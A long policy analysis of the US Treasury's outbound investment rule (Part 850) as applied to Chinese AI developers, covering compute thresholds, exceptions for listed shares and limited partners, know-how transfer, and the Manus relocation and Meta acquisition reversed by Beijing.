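Even a correct count can mislead, since skilled engineers need fewer operations to reach the same performance. Epoch's errors give a rough idea of how many fewer. Epoch estimated from test scores that DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, took 4.6 × 10^24 operations, but DeepSeek had used only 1.0 × 10^24. If DeepSeek kept that advantage at larger scale, it could stay below 10^25 and still match a typical model trained with more than 4 × 10^25. Part of the gap may come from training data that suited the tests rather than from engineering skill. But V3's results also suggest an advantage. DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed other open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than ten times as many as V3.

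Of two companies with equally capable models, the one with less skilled engineers is more likely to have used enough compute to exceed the prohibition threshold. This is a serious weakness in a rule meant to limit the transfer of know-how.

When drafting the rule, the US Treasury asked whether the definitions should account for specialized models that need less computation because they learn from high-quality data, and for techniques that improve performance in other ways, such as step-by-step reasoning. The final rule kept the compute thresholds without adjusting for either. The Treasury said it would watch for better measures of AI capability and might use them in later updates.

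Distillation, which is training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), is harder still to handle with a compute test. If a start-up trains a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of a leading model's answers, the formula gives about 1.9 × 10^21 operations, less than 2 percent of the notice threshold. The start-up did not train the teacher, so the teacher's compute does not seem to count. The student can still gain a good deal of the teacher's ability in a narrow field such as mathematics. DeepSeek improved several small Qwen and Llama models this way with about 800,000 examples generated by its R1 model. Distillation does not require an investor, and the teacher's owner may not know it is happening.

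The compute thresholds may also cover companies that only fine-tune, which means training a finished model a little further for their own purposes. Under the final rule, a company "develops" an AI system if it substantively modifies someone else's. The US Treasury counts changes as substantive if they advance or repurpose the model's performance or remove its safeguards. It made an exception for companies that fine-tune a model strictly for internal, non-commercial use, unless that use is military or one of a few others the rule lists. The exception suggests that the original model's training counts toward the thresholds, since the extra training is usually too small to reach them. So a ten-person company in Shenzhen that adapts Llama 3.1 405B and sells the result may be developing a system trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. On that reading, Americans could not buy its shares, although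 they could have bought shares in DeepSeek, which knew far more about training models.

Most recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. These operations are part of training and should count, but the simple formula omits those used to generate the attempts, about two per active parameter for each token. Learning from the attempts takes the usual six, for a total of eight. A developer that put DeepSeek-V3 through a trillion tokens of this training would add about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 9 percent, to the model's training compute. It would need around 23 trillion tokens to reach the prohibition. A developer can therefore improve a model a great deal without leaving the notice band. Outside estimates are also least reliable for reasoning models, because these models do extra computation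 when they answer and Epoch AI therefore does not use test scores to estimate their training compute.

### Companies that have not trained anything

A new company has no training run to measure against the compute thresholds. Sequoia's China arm first invested in Moonshot more than two years before the release of Kimi K2. An American fund making such an investment under Part 850 would have to judge the company by its plans.

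The rule gives only limited guidance on how to do so. For joint ventures and new operations that an American investor sets up in China, the investor's knowledge or plans are enough to bring the deal within the rule. Whether the rule covers an ordinary purchase of shares depends on what the investor knows about the company's work at the time. The definition of "develop" includes design, so a company that has designed a very large model but not yet trained it might count. But the thresholds refer to how a system "is trained", which is hard to apply to a system that does not yet exist. The US Treasury conceded that it can be hard to tell how an early-stage start-up intends its AI system to be used, and said it would judge investors on the information available when they made the deal.

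This timing matters because early investors probably have the most to teach, and most of the American deals that CSET counted were at venture stages. A company uses the least compute when it is most likely to need help with hiring, management and raising its next round of funding. By the time it can pay for a training run of 10^25 operations, it usually has experienced managers and other investors. ByteDance, for example, no longer needs an American fund to make introductions. The prohibition threshold is therefore a poor way to identify the companies that would gain the most know-how from an American investor.

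One commenter suggested a test that would apply somewhat earlier, based on a company's computing cluster, including how fast its chips can exchange data. A start-up that has assembled ten thousand advanced chips has shown its intentions, even if it hasn't trained a model yet. The US Treasury said it would consider the idea for a future update because it needed more time to work out how to avoid covering clusters used for ordinary commercial purposes. A cluster test would miss companies that rent their chips and founders who still have only a plan.

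### The case for a number

The best argument for the thresholds is that investors have to apply the rule themselves and can be penalized for mistakes. To decide whether a system was designed for military use, the US Treasury suggests looking at the developer's funding, its customers, how far it customized the model, its test results and its training data. Two careful lawyers could disagree after reviewing all of this, but they would almost always get the same answer from a parameter count and a token count. One commenter acknowledged the limits of compute but still called it easier to administer than other criteria, and the Treasury noted that in some cases it would save investors from judging a developer's intentions.

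Most small companies also fall below the compute thresholds. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of training a model with 10^23 operations at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. It identifies 81 models above that level worldwide and another 86 that might be. At a similar price per operation, 10^25 would cost tens of millions of dollars, so a company wouldn't reach that level unintentionally. A start-up that trains a small model to read X-rays falls below the thresholds, and its American investors don't have to file anything because of them.

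The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. The Treasury rejected a public list of forbidden companies because it would soon be out of date and companies could restructure to avoid it. It rejected licenses for individual deals, which the US-China Business Council had also suggested, because reviewing each deal would take too much time and staff and would probably lead to few approvals. A threshold based on test scores would be closer to what the government cares about, but developers could hold back their best results or score badly on purpose.

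These are good reasons to have a number, but they don't favor 10^25 over 10^24. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. As developers use more compute, ordinary models pass it. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As methods improve, dangerous models can also stay below it. Businesses that complain about the first problem want the thresholds raised, but the second is a reason to lower them.

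To deal with this, Part 850 requires the Treasury to reassess the figures periodically and update them where appropriate. The proposed rule (Part 851) would drop the thresholds altogether. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes this to a recognition that AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The Treasury could have made a smaller change by lowering the threshold for the general prohibition to 10^24, one of the figures it considered in 2024. That would have covered DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 and still left investors with a number they could check.

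## Routes the rule leaves open

An American can legally own part of a Chinese AI developer whose models far exceed the prohibition threshold, because Part 850 excepts some deals it would otherwise cover, including buying shares on a stock exchange. Other routes fall outside the rule because they pass on know-how without any investment.

The US Treasury based most of the exceptions on how likely the American investor was to pass intangible benefits to the Chinese company. It based a few others on fairness or on avoiding disruption to businesses that Americans already own.

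### Listed shares and funds

Americans may buy any security that trades on an exchange or over the counter, in any country and in any amount. They may also buy shares in investment companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, such as index funds and mutual funds, even if those funds hold Chinese AI stocks. This second exception covers people who buy into a fund but not the fund's own investments, so an American mutual fund that buys shares in a private Chinese AI developer is making a covered transaction.

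One commenter called the exception for listed shares a "passive-index loophole". The US Treasury answered that it had made "a considered decision" to leave out investments unlikely to transfer intangible benefits. ICI (2025), the trade association for American funds, called the exception a key element of a workable program.

The reasoning holds for a teacher whose retirement fund owns a sliver of Tencent, since Tencent will never hear from her. It is weaker for a hedge fund with 4 percent of a smaller company. Several commenters wanted a general exception for small deals, for example those under 5 percent of a company's shares, on the ground that such investors are usually passive. The Treasury refused, partly because even a 4 percent stake can give an investor "significant opportunity and incentive" to help. It added that young companies may want an investor's endorsement and contacts as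 much as the money. Yet the exception for listed shares has no upper limit on the size of the stake. (Part 851, as proposed, would keep that exception and apply only to investments above $50,000, Wiseman and Tang report.)

### Limited partners

Part 850 treats a stake in a foreign fund differently from a stake in an American fund, which must itself comply with the rule. Suppose an American becomes a limited partner in a foreign fund, knowing that it will probably invest in Chinese AI, semiconductor or quantum companies. If the fund then makes a deal that the rule would cover if an American made it, the limited partner's own investment becomes a covered transaction.

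The limited partner can avoid this in two ways. It can commit no more than $2 million, counting any related investment vehicles of the fund, or it can invest any amount if it first obtains a binding contractual assurance that the fund will not use its money for prohibited or notifiable deals.

The US Treasury's draft offered two versions of the exception. One would have let passive limited partners supply up to half of a fund's assets, and the other set a limit of $1 million. A number of commenters preferred the first, and none preferred the second. One commenter reported that 255 of 400 randomly chosen investments by limited partners in its funds were above $1 million. The Treasury still chose a dollar limit, but raised it to $2 million. It argued that a large institution can help a Chinese company without giving advice, because the company can use the connection to gain legitimacy and raise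 more money.

The contractual alternative does not fit this argument well. If a university endowment puts $40 million into a $100 million foreign fund and obtains the assurance, the fund can still invest $20 million of its other investors' money in a prohibited AI developer. The endowment's money pays for other deals, which frees the rest for the developer, and the developer can still point out that a famous university invests in its backer. One commenter warned of a loophole unless the fund promised to keep all of its capital out of such deals. The Treasury did not require that promise. It reasoned that a limited partner with no money in the company has little reason to help it, and said it expected such a partner to receive none of the returns from that investment.

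### Buyouts, subsidiaries and earlier commitments

An American may buy out all the Chinese owners of a company, provided that the company no longer counts as Chinese under the rule afterwards. The US Treasury reasoned that the American's help cannot benefit a Chinese owner if none remains. But a company headquartered in Beijing counts as Chinese whoever owns it, so the exception is mainly useful for companies based elsewhere, including those that have moved abroad, as Manus did. Two commenters wanted the exception to cover majority purchases as well, but the Treasury refused because an American with 51 percent and a Chinese owner with 49 percent would in effect have a joint venture.

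The exception for transfers within a company protects American businesses that already operate in China. An American parent may keep funding a subsidiary's covered activities if the subsidiary was doing them before 2 January 2025. It may also fund new work that the rule does not cover, but it may not use the subsidiary to start a new covered activity. This limit is harder to apply to AI than to a factory. A laboratory that trained a model with 10^24 operations in 2024 may want to train one with more than 10^25, which is arguably a new activity because the rule lists it separately. The Treasury declined to provide a list of examples.

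The last of these exceptions covers money that an investor promised to a fund before the rule took effect. Funds collect this money as they find companies to buy, and an investor that refuses to pay breaks its contract. The Treasury first proposed to protect only promises made before Biden signed the order in August 2023. It later moved the date to 2 January 2025 out of fairness, which gave investors almost 17 months after the order to make new commitments. The Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that the exception does not cover an investor that signed a contract in 2024 to buy shares in a particular Chinese company and completed the purchase in 2025.

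### The limit on shareholder rights

The exceptions for listed shares, registered funds and limited partners do not apply if the investment gives the American investor more than "standard minority shareholder protections" in the Chinese company. These protections are mostly vetoes, such as the power to stop majority shareholders from selling all the company's assets or having the company sign contracts with them. They also include the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution, but not the right to appoint a director. The exceptions for buyouts, transfers within a company and earlier commitments do not have this condition.

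The condition partly accounts for know-how transfer, because it denies the exceptions to investors who can appoint a director to the board. But it covers only the rights that come with the investment, and investors can help a company without them. For example, a shareholder who used to run a research laboratory can discuss training runs with a listed AI company's founder every week without affecting the exception.

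The Treasury has also relaxed the condition. In 2024 it had decided that the condition ruled out even a right to propose board candidates, because this was "a positive, not negative right". Chinese law automatically gives that right to shareholders with quite small stakes, perhaps as little as 1 percent, according to Debevoise's *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026) describes the result as an effective cap on American holdings in some listed companies.

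The Treasury reversed its position on 23 December 2025. According to Sidley's *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026), an investor may now have the right to nominate a director if similar shareholders get the same right simply by owning their shares. This is reasonable, since investors had not asked for the right and a 1 percent shareholder can rarely get anyone elected alone. But if the other shareholders elect an American fund's candidate, the company gains a director with the fund's experience and contacts, and the fund apparently keeps its exception.

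### Sequoia's China arm after the separation

In June 2023, two months before Biden's order, Sequoia announced that it would split into three independent firms, one of them for China. It said its regional businesses were backing competing companies and the shared brand caused confusion, though the growing hostility between Washington and Beijing was another obvious reason. The China firm, still led by Neil Shen, became HongShan, the Chinese name it had always used, so it kept its reputation among Chinese founders.

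HongShan also kept what it had learned. Its partners had worked within Sequoia since 2005, long enough to absorb the American firm's ways of choosing companies, finding managers and preparing for a stock market listing. They mainly lost future help, such as a colleague in California with a reason to introduce a founder to American customers, though Part 850 does not stop former colleagues from talking to each other.

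The rule barely restricts HongShan itself. Part 850 places its duties on US persons, meaning US citizens, permanent residents and entities, and anyone in the United States. If HongShan's dollar funds are foreign entities run from China or Hong Kong, as seems likely, they are not US persons and may buy shares in any Chinese AI developer. Sequoia separated from HongShan before the rule took effect. If Sequoia still controlled these funds or served as their investment adviser, it would have to take "all reasonable steps" to keep them out of prohibited deals.

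HongShan's American limited partners do have duties. In a Treasury Department example, an American invests in a new foreign fund whose prospectus mentions Chinese AI companies. A year after it finishes fundraising, the fund makes a deal that would be prohibited for an American. The American's investment in the fund is then prohibited too, although a limited partner does not choose the fund's deals. An American pension fund would therefore be unwise to put more than $2 million into a new HongShan fund without the contractual assurance.

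The rule does not block investors from honoring binding commitments they made to funds before it took effect in January 2025. HongShan reportedly raised about $9 billion in 2022, when it was still part of Sequoia. Suppose an American endowment promised $50 million to one of those funds and had paid in $30 million by January 2025. HongShan can still call the other $20 million and invest it in a company whose shares the endowment could not legally buy itself. This money will run out as the funds finish investing.

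American citizens may also continue to work at HongShan. They may not approve or negotiate a deal that would be prohibited for an American, but they can recuse themselves and leave the decision to colleagues. They may take part in deals that would only be notifiable, and do not have to report them. A Chinese partner is subject to the same restriction while she is in the United States, so she would break the rule by approving a prohibited investment by phone from San Francisco, but could approve it legally once back in Beijing.

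Part 850 can reduce the American share of HongShan's future funds, but it does little to restrict the advice HongShan's partners give founders.

### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of large general-purpose models, followed a day later. Whether an American could buy shares in either company depended on the stage at which they bought them.

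Companies that list in Hong Kong often recruit cornerstone investors, who agree in advance to buy a fixed amount at the offer price and usually to hold it for at least six months. They sign while the company is still private. Until the guidance of December 2025, investors did not know whether the exception for listed shares covered such an agreement. Sidley reports that the Treasury then decided that the relevant time is settlement, when the investor receives the shares. Simpson Thacher (2026) thought this would help cornerstone investors. But Debevoise points out that an investor or underwriter that receives its shares before trading begins may still be making a covered transaction.

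| Stage | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Private funding round in 2025 | Prohibited, because Zhipu is on the Entity List | Notice or prohibition, depending on its models' compute and purpose |
| Offering, with shares received before trading begins | Probably prohibited | Probably notice or prohibition |
| Offering, with shares received after trading begins | Excepted | Excepted |
| Purchase on the exchange | Excepted | Excepted |
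| Later offering of the same class of shares | Excepted | Excepted |

In each excepted case, the investor must not gain more than the standard minority rights.

In 2025, Zhipu's place on the Entity List kept Americans out of its private funding rounds. Within a year, Zhipu had gone public and Americans could buy its shares through a broker, because the rule's exception for publicly traded shares does not exclude companies on the Entity List. Americans still cannot buy listed shares of companies on a separate Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies.

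The exception is defensible if the concern is know-how, since a listed company gains little of it from an American who buys shares through a broker. But it leaves a large gap in any attempt to restrict funding. A company receives nothing when investors trade its existing shares, but it receives the proceeds of an offering and can spend them on chips and engineers. The December guidance also extends the exception to notes that convert only into listed shares, and to later offerings if the new shares are interchangeable with those already trading. Zhipu can therefore raise new American money for its next model.

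The exception probably helps private developers too. A fund in Singapore will pay more for shares in a start-up if it expects to sell them later on an exchange where Americans can buy.

### Know-how without an investment

A former head of training at an American laboratory may advise a Chinese AI developer for a fee. The Treasury Department confirms that consulting contracts and technology licenses are not covered transactions unless the parties use them to evade the rule. But a consultant who takes shares in a private developer instead of cash is probably making a covered transaction, even if the advice is the same.

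Export controls apply to some of this advice. An American needs a license to share technology that the Commerce Department controls for export to China. For a company on the Entity List, such as Zhipu, the requirement generally extends to unpublished technology that is subject to US export rules but not sensitive enough to appear on the control list. Neither requirement covers ordinary advice on organizing a research team. The COINS Act addresses know-how transfer more directly. Its exception for contracts connected with a covered deal leaves out contracts for "technology transfer or technical knowledge transfer", according to Cleary Gottlieb. But that exclusion does not in itself restrict such contracts when there is no investment.

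Hiring carries more know-how than advice does, and Part 850 makes hiring easier. The US Treasury added an exception for employees who receive shares or stock options as part of their pay. An American engineer can therefore join DeepSeek, build its training systems and earn a stake in the company. An American investor who wanted to buy the same stake and have no further involvement would have to notify the Treasury, or might not be allowed to buy it at all. If the danger is know-how transfer, the rule should be stricter on the engineer than on the investor.

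Trade secret law can punish an engineer who takes confidential files or methods to a new employer, but it does not stop the engineer from using general skills there. California, where several leading American AI laboratories are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, and some Americans left Chinese chip companies as a result. No equally broad restriction applies to helping a Chinese company train an ordinary commercial model.

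Licensing is easier to control because the parties usually have to write down what they are transferring. If a license includes controlled technology, the American company needs permission from the Commerce Department. But published information is generally exempt, so a Chinese developer can download an open-weight American model and study the accompanying paper without a license or a contract. The Treasury also indicated that it did not mean to cover research collaborations between universities.

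Corporate research centers in China may have trained more AI researchers than any venture fund. Microsoft opened one in Beijing in 1998. In 2015, four researchers there published ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Three of them later joined or helped to found Chinese AI companies. Part 850 would cover a new center if its American owner planned for it to do listed AI work, but an exception lets an existing center continue what it was already doing. The Treasury wanted to limit the exception to subsidiaries that the American parent controls, because other companies might pass benefits on to the Chinese government. But that control does not extend to researchers who resign. Export controls apply to technology that the parent sends to the center, and trade secret law protects the company's confidential work.

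Investors who already own shares can go on helping too. Part 850 applies to new purchases, so an American fund that joined a Beijing developer's board in 2023 can keep its seat and its shares, and comes under the rule only if it buys more. The same is true if a Chinese company moves into AI after an American has invested in it. The Treasury Department says investors have no continuing duty to monitor for such changes if they made a proper inquiry when they invested and had no reason to expect the company to change.

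### Investors from third countries

A fund in Abu Dhabi or Singapore that Americans do not control has no duties under Part 850. Such funds can easily replace American money. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, invested in Zhipu in 2024, for example. It is less clear that these funds can replace American help, because a fund's contacts depend on its staff and the companies it has backed.

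Americans who work for a foreign fund must recuse themselves from prohibited deals if they have the authority to make decisions, but more junior employees need not. In one of the Treasury Department's examples, an American accountant at a foreign company examines the finances of a target that Americans may not buy. This is allowed because the accountant has no authority over the decision. By the same reasoning, an American engineer at a foreign fund could assess the target's models.

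Other countries' laws may apply to these investors. Taiwan, for instance, reviews its companies' investments in mainland China. The US Treasury created an exception for certain deals involving countries with similar programs, to encourage more governments to adopt such programs. One commenter doubted that the exception would persuade any government, because it would help only a few businesses in each country.

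### Choices and oversights

The US Treasury left most of these routes open on purpose. Commenters raised index funds, licensing and existing subsidiaries while it was drafting the rule, and it explained why it was leaving them open. In some cases it may also have lacked the power to do more. When one commenter asked it to make index providers consult the public before changing their indexes, the Treasury replied that Biden's order gave it no such authority. Part 850 also exempts conduct that the emergency-powers law protects, which includes personal communications and the exchange of published material.

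The contractual assurance for limited partners looks more like a mistake. The Treasury had just argued that a large institution's name is valuable to a Chinese company even if the institution is passive, but it then let institutions of any size invest in the fund backing the company.

The recusal provision may leave another route open. An American at a foreign fund must stay out of the decision, the documents and the negotiations, but the provision's list includes nothing that happens after the purchase. An American partner can sit out the vote on a prohibited investment and start coaching the founder the following week, when most of the useful help begins. The Treasury could add such coaching to the list, but it would then be regulating advice, which it has said it is not trying to do.

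## Manus: an American investment, a move to Singapore and a sale reversed by Beijing

A Chinese AI company that wants American money can also try moving abroad. Manus develops an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, such as planning a trip or screening job applications. The company left Beijing for Singapore in 2025, soon after the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark bought shares in it. Meta bought the company that December, and four months later the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale.

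### From Beijing to Meta

Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, started in Beijing in 2022. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its first product as a browser extension that gave users several AI models in one place. According to an article by a Chinese disputes lawyer, published by the legal directory Chambers, engineers at the Beijing company developed the early version of Manus, and the founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28 percent of that company in early 2025. The group had also had a Singapore company since about 2023.

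Manus opened to invited users around 6 March 2025, and videos of it at work spread quickly. In April or May it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, and a Benchmark partner joined its board. The press put its value at about $500 million. Tencent and HongShan, Sequoia's former China arm, were already shareholders, according to the trade publication Foreign Investment Watch.

On 9 May, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that the Treasury had sent Benchmark an inquiry asking whether Part 850 covered the investment and, if not, why not. The Treasury sent it after other technology investors had publicly criticised the deal. One of them, Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital, said the deal "makes zero sense".

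Manus then left China. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* dates the move to June 2025. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) reports that Manus closed most of its Chinese operations and cut staff in July. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and was earning more than $100 million a year from subscriptions.

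Meta announced the purchase on 29 December. The Wall Street Journal put the price at more than $2 billion, according to Fortune (2025), and other estimates reached $2.5 billion. Neither company published a figure.

### Why Manus moved

*The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes relocation as a common response to Part 850. Pension funds and other large investors worry about their exposure to China, so they press the venture funds that manage their money, which in turn press the companies. Contracts may require key staff to leave China and the company to stop serving Chinese customers, and even to block Chinese internet addresses. Some also require the company to buy back the investor's shares if a regulator intervenes.

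The timing at Manus fits this account, since the move followed Benchmark's investment and the Treasury's inquiry by only a month or two. But neither Benchmark nor Manus has published the contract, and Manus had business reasons to move. Fortune (2025) linked the move to Manus's plans to expand globally. Morgan Lewis writes that AI companies have restructured this way for several years, so a rule that took effect in January 2025 can't be the only cause.

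### Whether Part 850 covered Benchmark's investment

Several American law firms advised Benchmark that it did not need to notify the Treasury. According to Semafor, the lawyers argued that Manus was not really based in China and did not develop its own AI models.

On the first point, they noted that the parent company was incorporated in the Cayman Islands and that its employees worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China. Manus also kept its data outside China, on servers run by Western companies.

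Part 850 does not consider where a company stores its data. A company registered in the Cayman Islands still counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters or principal place of business in China, or if Chinese people and companies hold at least half of its shares or votes. Manus probably met at least one of these tests when Benchmark invested. Foreign Investment Watch described it as headquartered in Beijing. The $75 million investment would have bought about 15 percent of a company worth $500 million. Most of the rest presumably belonged to the Chinese founders and earlier investors such as Tencent and HongShan, though Manus has not published its shareholdings.

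Manus's departure that summer could not change the answer, because the rule depends on the company's status at the time of the deal. Morgan Lewis places the restructuring before the dollar funding, an order that would have helped Benchmark, but the dated reports place it afterwards. Rhodium Group writes that the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the company had moved to Singapore. If so, the move was a poor reason for the difficulty, because the inquiry had begun earlier.

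The lawyers' argument about models was stronger. They called Manus a "wrapper", a product built around models that other companies had trained. Manus used Anthropic's Claude and models from Alibaba, and fine-tuned only some of them. The lawyers argued that a company that trains no models of its own does not advance AI in China.

Semafor pointed to evidence on the other side. Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities its makers had not built in. Much recent progress in AI has also come from running models better instead of training bigger ones, and a company like Manus could contribute to that.

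Whether Part 850 covers an investment depends on the AI system's purpose and training compute, not on whether the company advances AI. Manus had no evident military or surveillance purpose, so coverage depends on whether its fine-tuning changed a model enough to count as developing one. The exception for internal use would not have applied, because Manus sold subscriptions.

Suppose Manus had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train. If the original training counts, the system would fall between the general thresholds for notice and prohibition, and the investor would have had to file a notice. A model one-tenth the size, trained on the same text, would also exceed the notice threshold. The prohibition is much less likely to have applied, because none of the Chinese models that Epoch AI listed above 10^25 operations came from Alibaba.

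So even on the stricter reading, Benchmark could probably have made the investment legally, as long as it notified the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. That period may not have ended when Semafor published its report.

Meta's purchase was easier to defend. Meta could rely on the exception for buyouts because by December Manus had its headquarters in Singapore, and the sale would leave the company with no Chinese owners.

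| | Benchmark, spring 2025 | Meta, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of Manus | Probably Beijing | Singapore |
| Chinese ownership | Probably at least half | None after the purchase |
| Likely treatment under Part 850 | Notice, if the fine-tuning counted | Excepted as a buyout |

### Beijing's order

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess the sale under its rules on export controls, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and mergers. In March The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave the country for the time being. According to the Chambers article, this was guidance and not a formal exit ban. The ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

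On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to revoke it. It did so in one sentence, which Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives in English. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026).

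The NDRC acted under security review measures that took effect in January 2021. They cover foreign investments that give the investor control of a business in fields such as important information technology, internet services and key technologies. If officials find a threat to national security, they can prohibit the investment and, if it is already complete, make the investor dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) writes that the Manus decision is probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI.

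It is not obvious why the measures applied, since Meta is an American company and the company it bought was in Singapore. The NDRC published no reasoning, and Chinese law allows no appeal against its decision, so lawyers have had to reconstruct the argument. The Chambers article notes that China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly", and that the NDRC prohibited the acquisition of the "Manus project" rather than the shares of a named company. On this reading, the project began in Beijing and continued in Singapore with the same product and much of the same team, so buying the Singapore company was an indirect investment in a Chinese project.

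This is a very broad reading of "indirectly" for a company that reported no employees in China by the time of the sale. The argument is stronger if the Beijing company still existed, but Morgan Lewis writes that Manus had dissolved it. However, *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026), a brief October 2026 report in a Chinese business newspaper, named Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology as the parent of Manus. Either the dissolution was never completed or the group has since returned to a Chinese parent.

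China also had export controls, but they were poorly suited to this case. Morgan Lewis explains that China's list of restricted technologies has no entry for large language models, generative AI or agents. The closest entry covers recommendation algorithms and certain speech technologies for Chinese and minority languages. Officials also could not have used export controls to reverse a completed sale.

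Enforcing such an order abroad depends on what the parties still have to lose in China. Morgan Lewis mentions the founders' families and the buyer's suppliers, revenue and market access. Beijing would find it much harder to compel an acquirer with no business in China and a founder with no relatives there.

### Who owns Manus now

By June Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus and shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems, according to TechDefused's *Meta severs Manus data access as $2 billion buyout is unwound*. Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again, and formally did so on 1 September. Xiao, Ji and the third founder, Zhang Tao, still run it, as 智东西's *超33亿元！Manus拿下国内Agent创企最大单笔融资，腾讯投了* (2026) reports.

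Former shareholders bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026), citing a person close to the company, names Tencent, HongShan and the Chinese venture fund ZhenFund among the buyers. In October the same three took part in a new round of more than $500 million led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, both of which have invested in DeepSeek. TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026) reports that the announcement gave no valuation. If the $4 billion valuation in earlier press reports is right, $500 million bought between 11 and 12.5 percent of the company.

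Manus therefore appears to belong mainly to Chinese investors, probably together with its founders and staff. Benchmark, an American venture firm, is not among the named buyers or the named investors in the October round. If it has left, the order did not restore the situation before Meta's purchase, when Benchmark held shares and a board seat.

In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) carried a report that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. The company is hiring in China again, and after the October round it advertised 17 positions there and abroad.

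### Where the know-how went

Benchmark sat on Manus's board for about eight months before the sale to Meta. It had invested early in eBay, Twitter, Uber and Snap, so it could teach Xiao much about running a fast-growing consumer internet company. It could also introduce him to American recruits, customers and possible buyers. This is the help that Biden's order describes, and Manus's sales grew quickly while Benchmark was a shareholder. But the product had already attracted huge attention before Benchmark invested, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth came from Benchmark's advice.

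There is little sign that Benchmark taught Manus anything about building AI. In 2024, before the American firm invested, Ji published a series of open models meant to reproduce the reasoning of OpenAI's o1, along with what he had learned from making them. He thought the lessons were "worth the equivalent of dozens of H100 GPUs", which are advanced chips.

The move to Singapore took know-how out of China. Most of the Chinese staff, including the core team, reportedly moved and continued the work together. This matters because much of an engineering team's knowledge lies in how its members cooperate. The employees who lost their jobs in July also had some of the know-how, and nothing in Part 850 kept them from joining another Chinese developer.

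Meta then had the team for about five months before cutting off access. It had planned to put agents into its consumer and business products, including its Meta AI assistant, and described the two teams as already "deeply integrated", according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster. Engineers at Meta could have learned how Manus divides a job into steps, chooses a model for each one and recovers from mistakes. After the deal collapsed, Meta stepped up its own work on agents and released an app called Muse, Deutscher reports. Meta may have used lessons from Manus, but it also had many AI researchers of its own, and neither company has said what know-how was transferred.

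Know-how could also have passed from Meta to Manus. Until June, Manus employees worked inside Meta and had access to its internal data systems. They could see how Meta tests software on a very large scale, which ideas it had tried and what it planned to build. Those employees now work for a company that Chinese investors bought back. Five months inside Meta may have transferred more American know-how to Chinese developers than eight months with a Benchmark partner on the board. Part 850 does not cover this kind of transfer, because Meta's return of the company to its former shareholders was not an American investment in China. Export controls and confidentiality agreements could cover specific technology or documents.

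The order to unwind the sale could recover the shares, and Meta could close accounts and delete files. But when Manus told some users in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete everything they had generated since the day of Meta's purchase, it also gave them a tool to back up the data beforehand and restore it to the independent company's systems two days later.

No such tool exists for what the engineers learned. The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) compares unwinding the deal to unscrambling eggs. Four weeks after becoming independent, Manus released a new version of its agent, built on its own framework, Cascade. In one test it used 23.2 percent fewer tokens than the previous system and finished tasks 28.2 percent faster. Some of that work had probably begun while Meta still owned the company, and neither side could easily say which ideas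 came from whom.

### China's wider limits in 2026

Washington feared that an American investor would carry know-how into China, while Beijing seems to have worried that know-how would leave with the company. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) reports that the deal had been criticized for leaking technology to the United States. Beijing had better evidence for its concern in this case, because a whole team of engineers had moved, while Benchmark had apparently contributed money and business advice.

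Morgan Lewis sees two other interests behind the decision. Chinese universities and public research programs had helped train people whose work would now benefit a foreign company. If Manus had succeeded, other founders could have copied its method of building the product in China, moving the company to Singapore and selling it to an American buyer.

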